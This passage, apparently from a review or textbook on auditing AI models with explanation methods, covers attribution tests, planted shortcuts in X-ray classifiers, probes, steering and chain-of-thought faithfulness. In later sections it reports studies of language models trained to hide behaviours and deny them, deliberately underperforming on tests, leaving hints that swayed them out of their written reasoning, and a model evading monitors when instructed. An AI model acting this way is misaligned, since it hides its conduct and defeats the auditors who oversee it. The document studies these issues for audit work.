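In the full experiment, Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photo collections and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain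 why these variants worked so well.

ROAR requires retraining, which takes computing time and produces a different network from the model under audit. If two regions of an X-ray carry the same information, the audited model may use only one of them. When that region is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high even though the attribution was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend removing pixels in stages, so that accuracy drops suddenly once every copy of the information is gone.

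The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an attribution picks out a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network may learn to recognise the species from its outline. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shapes alone held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. They proposed a revised test, ROAD (remove and debias), to reduce this leakage.

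*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) identifies a further problem with both tests. In its example, an image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. Some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second. A faithful attribution highlights whichever pixel the model uses. If that is the second pixel, ROAR deletes it, but the first pixel still reveals the label, so the attribution gets a poor score. An attribution that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score, even though it reveals nothing about the model. ROAR therefore favors attributions that find what predicts the label in the data, while an auditor needs to know what the model being audited relies on.

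In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues show how easily this can distort a benchmark. They blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses nothing but the map, so it cannot add information about the model. In symbols,

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred map, $X$ is the image, $Z$ stands for the model and the attribution method, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

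This is probably because deletion guided by blurred maps removes solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered dots does. Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph at random, without using any information about a model. A network retrained on images with scattered pixels missing was right 71% of the time, compared with 28% for one retrained on images missing a single rectangle. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues still see a use for the tests, but they want researchers to report map smoothness alongside the scores. A developer who cites a ROAR ranking to defend a choice of method should have to report it too.

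### Planting a known shortcut

A tester can build a model with a known flaw and check whether an attribution reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays (for estimating a child's bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class, so that a network could learn this signal instead of the task.

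They then tested whether the network had learned to rely on the planted signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class paired with the signal. A network counted as a shortcut model if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This check doesn't require attributions, but the auditor must already suspect which signal to add.

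The table shows the average SSIM for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues interpret 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
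| Normal model on tagged images, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, all four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it. A heat map can therefore give some help to an auditor who already suspects a visible tag, provided they choose tagged images and explain the score for the class associated with the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. That is worrying for medical audits, because some real shortcuts leave no mark that a reader could point to. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

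In the second row, the normal model did not use the tag, but its heat maps still resembled a picture of the tag moderately well. A heat map that highlights the tag may therefore be a false alarm. It is a reason to test the model with and without the tag, but it does not prove that the model uses the tag.

The third row represents an auditor who doesn't suspect a tag and looks at images without one. High similarity would mean that the shortcut model's maps look normal and don't reveal the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. Their figures support this well for Guided Backprop but less well for the other three methods, whose maps were only weakly similar by the paper's own scale. Although those maps changed, an auditor cannot tell from a changed map what caused the change, and seldom has a normal version of the model for comparison.

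Their experiment with people is better evidence for the conclusion. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. Some saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts in advance.

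Without a warning, participants who saw any of the explanations gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median was 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad and for the ranking of training images. Only the TCAV group rejected the model, and TCAV works only if someone has named the concept to test.

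*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, which measures whether the explanations differ but not whether a person with only one model and no warning would notice the shortcut.

Planted shortcuts provide an unusually clean test because the planted tag consistently marks one class and the network follows it almost every time. Real shortcuts can be less consistent. Chest drains, for example, appear in many sick patients and some healthy ones. A method that misses a planted tag is therefore unlikely to find subtler shortcuts, but it may miss the chest drain even if it finds the tag.

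### The impossibility theorem

The failures described so far were found in experiments, and a better method might avoid them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some failures are unavoidable for a large family of methods. This family, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, consists of methods that satisfy both linearity and completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the total change from the baseline.

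Two functions of a single input show how the failure arises. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $g(x) = \max(x - 1, 0)$, with a baseline of 0. The function $f$ is the flat-topped model that Sundararajan and colleagues used against plain gradients, while $g$ stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 1 and then starts to rise. At $x = 2$ both equal 1. The integrated gradients are

$$IG(f) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1, \qquad IG(g) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

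because each function has a slope of 1 along half of the path and a slope of 0 along the other half. Now increase $x$ to 2.1. The value of $f$ is still 1, but $g$ rises to 1.1. The score is the same for two functions that respond differently to a small change.

With a single input, completeness alone forces the score to be 1 in both cases, so dividing the credit differently would not help. If $x$ measured how far a patient's oxygen had fallen, a doctor could not tell from the score whether a further fall would raise the predicted risk.

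The theorem extends this to models with many inputs under two assumptions. The class of possible models must include functions that bend several times, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The auditor's question must also concern the model's behaviour in a limited region around the case, so that the model can behave in any way between that region and the baseline. There are then models on which any given rule for turning scores into a yes or no answer does no better than random guessing. On these models, the rule gives a yes at least as often when the true answer is no as when it is yes.

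This is a statement about the worst case. It does not show that SHAP misleads on a typical model, and it says nothing against the scores as a division of credit, which is all that completeness promises. It also leaves several ways out:

- If the auditor knows that the model is linear, a score of 1 at $x = 2$ means that the slope is 1/2, and that settles how the model responds everywhere.
- A plain gradient is not complete, and it separates the two functions at once, since the slope at $x = 2$ is 0 for $f$ and 1 for $g$. It can do so only for very small changes.
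- The auditor can put the question to the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once someone has defined the task concretely, repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Direct evaluation needs only black-box access, so an outside auditor can use it. It requires many model runs when the question covers many inputs, and the auditor still has to think of which input change to test.

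*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result and presents it as bleaker because it applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The result arises because separate scores cannot represent features that work together, so the paper proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the earlier risk example, fever and low oxygen added 20 points only in combination, and a score for the pair could report those 20 points without dividing them. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to grouped scores, however, because the example with $f$ and $g$ has only one feature.

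### When methods disagree about the same case

At $x = 2$, a plain gradient gives $f$ a score of 0 and integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small further change, while integrated gradients describes how the output got from its baseline value to its current one. An auditor should rule out differences in what the methods measure, including differences in baseline, before drawing conclusions from a conflict between attributions.

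Some disagreement between attribution methods is sampling noise. RISE builds its maps by hiding random parts of an image, so two runs on the same image can differ. *Beyond aggregate scores* measures this variation by running RISE on 64 images with three independent sets of 2,048 random masks and comparing the resulting maps. It reports the least stable comparison as well as the average. If two runs of one method differ as much as two methods do, sampling noise could explain the disagreement between the methods.

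The tests in this section rank methods differently, so they cannot always settle which one to trust. Guided Backprop failed the original randomisation test but best matched the planted tag. Plain gradients passed the randomisation test but did no better than chance under ROAR. Even within ROAR, the best variant started from plain gradients for two of the photograph collections and from Guided Backprop for the third. A developer with several methods and tests to choose from could probably find a pair that gives a favourable result, so auditors should fix both the method and the test before they see any results.

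Agreement between attribution methods can also be misleading. SHAP and integrated gradients both give $f$ and $g$ a score of 1, so the second method adds no information. Developers can also engineer agreement. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes how several researchers deliberately manipulated SHAP and LIME explanations to make discriminatory models look fair.

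If one attribution map shows the fracture detector relying on the hip and another shows it relying on the printed label, the auditor can cover the label with matching background on a few hundred X-rays and rerun the detector. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere tests whether the editing itself changes the scores. If the scores fall only when the label is covered, the detector was using the label.

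## Counterfactuals, internal probes and written reasoning

An auditor can test a change chosen in advance, for example by covering a label on an X-ray and rerunning the detector. Software can also search for counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that alter the output. With white-box access, the auditor can study the model's activations. If the system is a language model, the auditor may also have written reasoning to read.

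### The smallest change that alters the output

Almost any image can become a different diagnosis if enough of it changes, so the search looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \neq C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one, $C$ is the class the model assigns and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs.

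Suppose a hospital admits patients whose estimated risk of death is at least 50%. In the earlier risk example, a patient with fever and low oxygen had an estimate of 60%. The estimate falls to 30% without the fever and to 20% without the low oxygen, so either change would reverse the decision to admit. If $d$ counts the signs that change, the two counterfactuals are equally close to the original case. A developer who reported only the fever would be accurate but would omit that the decision also depended on low oxygen. Auditors should therefore ask for several counterfactuals per case and for the distance measure used to select them.

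Counterfactuals are easier to verify than attributions. The auditor runs the model on the altered input and checks whether the output changes, which requires only black-box access. But the result covers only one change to one case, and the same change may not affect the output for another patient.

The search for a counterfactual also needs limits on what it can change. Without them, the smallest change that alters the classifier's output might make a patient forty years younger in a table of measurements, or adjust scattered pixels in an image too faintly to see. The pixel changes show that the classifier is fragile, but a radiologist cannot tell from them which part of the anatomy it relies on.

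### Realistic images and revealing images

Developers usually make counterfactual images realistic by training a second network to generate them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this explains one black box with another. If the generator has learned that tumours come with swelling, it may add swelling that the classifier does not use. The paper argues that an auditor needs an image close to the original that the classifier classifies as diseased, even if no doctor would agree.

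Their method runs a program called ReX on each image in a reference set that the classifier labels as diseased. ReX covers different parts of the image and reruns the classifier to look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the same label when everything else is masked. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, so that masking those pixels changes the label.

For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the software finds the most similar diseased scan and retrieves the pixel values in that scan's explanation. It marks a small rectangle at the same position on the healthy scan and shifts the pixels inside towards those values in steps, rerunning the classifier after each one. If the image moves too far from the original before the label changes, the software tries a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, it smooths the edges.

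Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. With complete explanations, it changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.2 and 67% of the skin lesion photographs within 0.21, where distance is one minus the structural similarity index. The two generative methods they compared it with usually needed larger changes. One turned different scans into very similar pictures, which suggests that it had learned a single way to make the classifier predict a tumour.

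When Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, the generative methods succeeded more often than theirs. The comparison favours small edits, which their method is designed to make, and does not measure realism. A patch of tumour-coloured pixels may also change the label only because it looks unnatural, as in deletion tests. An auditor could check for this by inserting a patch of the same size with pixel values from healthy scans.

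The method depends on a varied reference set, and Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. Realistic counterfactuals still have an advantage when experts must name what changed, as in the audit of dermatology classifiers discussed later. For the fracture detector, an auditor could limit the search to the printed label and check whether changing only the label reverses the diagnosis.

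### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

Auditors usually train a probe on a model's activations by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the hazard.

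A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. For example, a network might compute one internal value for fever and another for low oxygen, then output 10% plus 30 percentage points if oxygen is low. A probe could read fever perfectly from the first value, yet changing that value would never alter the output. A probe can therefore provide evidence that a driving planner's activations distinguish pedestrians from lampposts, but not that the planner brakes because of the difference.

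A probe finds only what the auditor thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and penalises large values in $z$. An auditor then looks at which inputs activate a feature and names it, for example "chest pain". The name is an interpretation, and the feature may play no part in the output, as with information detected by a probe.

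To find out whether the model uses an internal value, the auditor has to change that value. In activation patching, the auditor runs the planner on a street with a pedestrian, saves one layer's activations, and copies them into a run on the same street without the pedestrian. If the planner now brakes, the copied activations carry information that affects braking. If it does not, another layer may still carry the same information. Patching can create combinations of activations that no real street would produce, so it needs controls, just as image edits do.

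### A triage model that missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods could correct a medical model's mistakes. They used 400 patient vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote half of the vignettes, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled them.

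Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A probe trained on the model's activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

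The subtraction mixes two different measures. Sensitivity depends on the threshold a system uses to classify a case as hazardous, while AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and also accounts for the harmless cases. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the vignettes correctly and the model answered 281 of 400 (70.3%) correctly, a gap of 26 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the answers. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt had the model advising a care coordinator, so it often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. The model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9% with a refined version of the software, but it still missed 39 hazards, which is a serious failure for triage.

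The probe's score may also be inflated. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that only recognised the physician's writing style would get 320 of the 400 cases right, with an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already scored 96% at the first layer, before the network had done much processing, which suggests that wording helped a great deal. Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's performance separately for the physician-written cases and the real messages. The probe was also trained on the physicians' labels, whereas the model received only a prompt, so some of the "knowledge" may be the probe's rather than the model's.

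Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the errors:

- **Concept steering** used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard.
- **Autoencoder steering** raised 20 hazard-related features in Qwen to their average level in correctly flagged cases.
- **Activation patching**, as they used the term, did not copy activations from another run. It added a direction to Qwen's activations at layer 22, calculated by subtracting the average for missed hazards from the average for detected ones.
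- **Truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering** added a direction calculated with the same formula at layer 23.

The table shows the best result reported for each method's main version, with random concepts as a control.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
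| Autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Its best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. At a strength of 1, patching and TSV steering each corrected as many cases as it made wrong. The paper's conclusion reports a net gain only for TSV steering, although its results also show one for patching.

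Even the gain of 15 is uncertain, because Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same cases they then tried to correct, and they ran out of computing time to test a random direction as a control at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction lost 6 cases while TSV steering gained 10, which is some evidence that the direction matters. They do not report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. A change that made the model flag hazards more often would correct missed hazards but also create false alarms.

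The autoencoder result is the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but the edit changed no outputs, and they suggest that later layers compensated for it. No autoencoder was available for Qwen, so they trained their own on about 63,000 activations from the same 400 vignettes. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. The lack of any change is also odd, because passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes some outputs. An auditor who got this result should first check that the edit reached the model.

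The study covers two small models and one task, so it does not establish that internal methods fail in general. But it gives auditors good reason to reject an argument that a system is safe because its developers can detect a hazard in its activations. Basu and colleagues propose a more modest use, using a probe to flag cases for human review. This use would need to be tested on messages from a single source.

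### Whether internal tools help an auditor

Correcting a model is harder than finding out what is wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well problems can be found in 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deferring to users who were wrong. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess to it.

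The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. It is a black-box tool, but it can't be used through a public chat window.

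Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

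Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but in one case they helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another model's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can surface the right evidence without the auditor reaching the right conclusion.

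These results give some support to Liu and colleagues' claim that black-box testing can provide most of the benefit of white-box access. However, they come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a fairly small AI auditor. A human expert might make better use of an autoencoder. Planted behaviours may also leave clearer internal traces than natural ones, which would make the internal tools look better than they are. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

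### Whether written reasoning discloses what changed an answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and an auditor can read it without special tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about the technique and found that 21.7% depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers, 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous systems and 3 of 13 for papers on law and finance.

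Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the chain must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They grant that sound reasoning is not strictly necessary, since a chain can accurately describe bad reasoning. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right and the described method was valid, so only examining the activations could reveal the mismatch.

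Auditors without that access can add a cue to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. For the legal research assistant, an auditor might ask whether a clause is enforceable, then ask again and add that a senior partner thinks it isn't. If the answer changes to match the partner's view but the reasoning cites only case law, it has left out the cue that changed the answer.

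Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

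| Hint towards the wrong answer | Disclosed, according to Sonnet | Disclosed, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

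The two classifiers disagree most on cases involving the professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any mention of an expert's belief, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain that notes the professor's opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds would count as disclosure under the keyword search, but might not under Sonnet's classification. An audit report that gives a disclosure rate should therefore define disclosure.

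The wording of the hints matters too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have been updated between the studies. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. These rates should not be applied to other models or other kinds of cue.

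An auditor who sees only final answers will miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. Young found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 such cases the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and that in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one choice out of four, which invites a short answer.

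### Reasoning about patients

Tests on medical questions have produced similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), two of three commercial models almost never acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. Acknowledging a misleading hint did not make a model any less likely to follow it, so written reasoning that mentions the hint can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or altering the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. For example, when they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain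 sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake. The stronger evidence is that the reasoning did not reflect the new fact. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written steps hardly changed accuracy, and that asking for no reasoning did not reduce it. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions may be easy to answer from memory, so larger models working on long patient records could behave differently.

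A third approach is to remove one step of the model's written reasoning at a time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues in which removing a single step affected the answer for only about 10% of steps. Removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it harmed it. This test can undercount influential steps, because if two steps state the same fact, removing only one changes nothing. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activations.

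### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can infer what a model did from its reasoning or actions. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, since written reasoning can omit much of the computation and still reveal what the observer needs to know.

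OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a measurement in which Astra performs a task and a second model reads its chain of thought to answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it. The score reflects both correct positive and correct negative answers. Most of the decline in the score came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap to Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

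The gap did not close for a set of health queries that included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to these queries mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an observer who saw only the answers did better than before. This is the reverse of the pattern Young found, so an auditor should collect both the chain of thought and the final answer.

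OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking its looped Transformer design further and building models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

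An auditor can measure how a patient's opinion affects a model's answers without using any written reasoning, by submitting each query several times with the opinion and several times without it. The repetitions show how much the answers vary by chance. The same test works for a driving model that states reasons for its manoeuvres, if the auditor can replay a scene with one object removed.

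## How an explanation becomes an audit finding

An explanation gives an auditor an observation, such as a heat map that is bright over a printed label. To turn the observation into a finding, the auditor states a hypothesis about what the model uses and changes that part of the input. As a control, the auditor also makes a similar change that should not matter. The auditor then measures the effect on outputs and errors and writes a conclusion limited to the cases, model version and setting tested. If there is a fault, someone has to fix it, and the auditor tests again. In SMACTR, most of this work belongs to the testing and reflection stages.

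According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit evaluates its evidence against the claim, the scope and the criteria. The auditor should fix all three before running the test. Otherwise a developer can explain away an unwelcome result, or an auditor can choose a threshold that the data happen to cross.

### A marker in the corner of an X-ray

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital audits a fracture detector whose developer claims that its output depends on the patient's anatomy and not on marks in the image. Technicians place a small metal letter in one corner of each X-ray to show the left or right side of the body. Many of the detector's heat maps are bright over this marker, so the auditor suspects that the detector uses it. That could happen if the training X-rays came from two hospitals that used different markers, and one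 hospital saw far more fractures than the other.

The auditor decides in advance that the claim fails if removing the marker changes predictions at least 5 percentage points more often than removing something irrelevant. They draw 200 X-rays at random from the hospital's recent emergency cases and make two copies of each. In one copy they cover the marker with matching background, and in the other they cover an equally large patch elsewhere. They then run the detector on the original and both copies.

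Removing the marker flips 48 of the 200 predictions (24%), and removing the other patch flips 6 (3%). The difference is

$$\frac{48 - 6}{200} = 0.21$$

or 21 percentage points. Its margin of error depends on how many X-rays flipped under both edits. In the least favourable case, where none did, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 28 points, which is still well above the threshold.

The auditor also needs confirmed diagnoses, because a flip is not necessarily an error. Suppose that 33 of the 48 flips corrected a wrong prediction and 15 made a right prediction wrong. Removing the markers would then leave 18 fewer errors in 200 X-rays. The 15 predictions that were right only with the marker present would also count as errors under Liu and colleagues' definition. Judging by the control, the editing itself may have caused a few of those 15 flips.

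The written finding could read: "Removing the corner marker changed the predictions of version 2.1 on 24% of 200 recent emergency X-rays from this hospital. Removing a patch of equal size elsewhere changed the predictions on 3%. The developer's claim does not hold here. The audit did not cover other marks, versions or hospitals."

### What the marker test leaves open

The 152 unchanged predictions do not show that the detector relied on the bone in those images. It may have used both the marker and another feature that carries the same information, such as the exposure settings of one hospital's scanner, so that removing only one of them does not change the prediction. The 24% may therefore understate how much the detector relies on irrelevant features.

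Confirming one shortcut does not rule out others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut in X-ray datasets for COVID-19. If such a classifier can tell the COVID-19 images from the rest, a diagnostic model could learn the same shortcut. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so an auditor who covers patches of an image would miss these shortcuts. Because the classifiers test the data, an auditor would still have to test whether a particular model had learned either shortcut.

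The marker example has a real counterpart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The detectors looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. According to Liu and colleagues, the tests showed that side markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a model. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease. If a second hospital places its markers the same way as the first, the shortcut works there too.

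### Remedy, retest and the rule of three

Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals standardise where technicians place side markers, remove the markers from the image or replace them with digital ones. The developer could also retrain the model on better data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers software that screens large collections of X-rays and selects some for manual review before anyone trains a model on them. It also cautions that more data alone does not necessarily fix shortcut learning.

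Each remedy can cause new errors. A detector trained on images with markers may do worse on some images without them, as with the 15 predictions in the invented case. The retest should measure overall accuracy as well as dependence on the marker. It should also use new X-rays, because a developer may have tuned the remedy to the original 200. Liu and colleagues say hospitals should report errors even when a local safeguard prevented harm, since other hospitals may lack that safeguard.

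Suppose the hospital installs software that blanks out the marker before the detector receives the image. The auditor checks 300 new X-rays and finds no marker left in any of them. The software may still fail occasionally. If it misses a share $p$ of markers, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

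$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. At that rate, a hospital that takes 20,000 such X-rays a year could still send about 200 with markers to the detector. One miss in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. An auditor would need 3,000 trials without a miss to support a claim of 0.1%.

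The trials must be independent and must represent the cases the system will meet. For example, 300 X-rays of 30 patients contain less information than X-rays of 300 patients. The same problem affects a safety case for an autonomous vehicle that cites 300 successful simulated crossings that differ only in the colour of the pedestrian's coat. The bound also covers only the failure the auditor checked for.

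### Internal evidence in written audit reports

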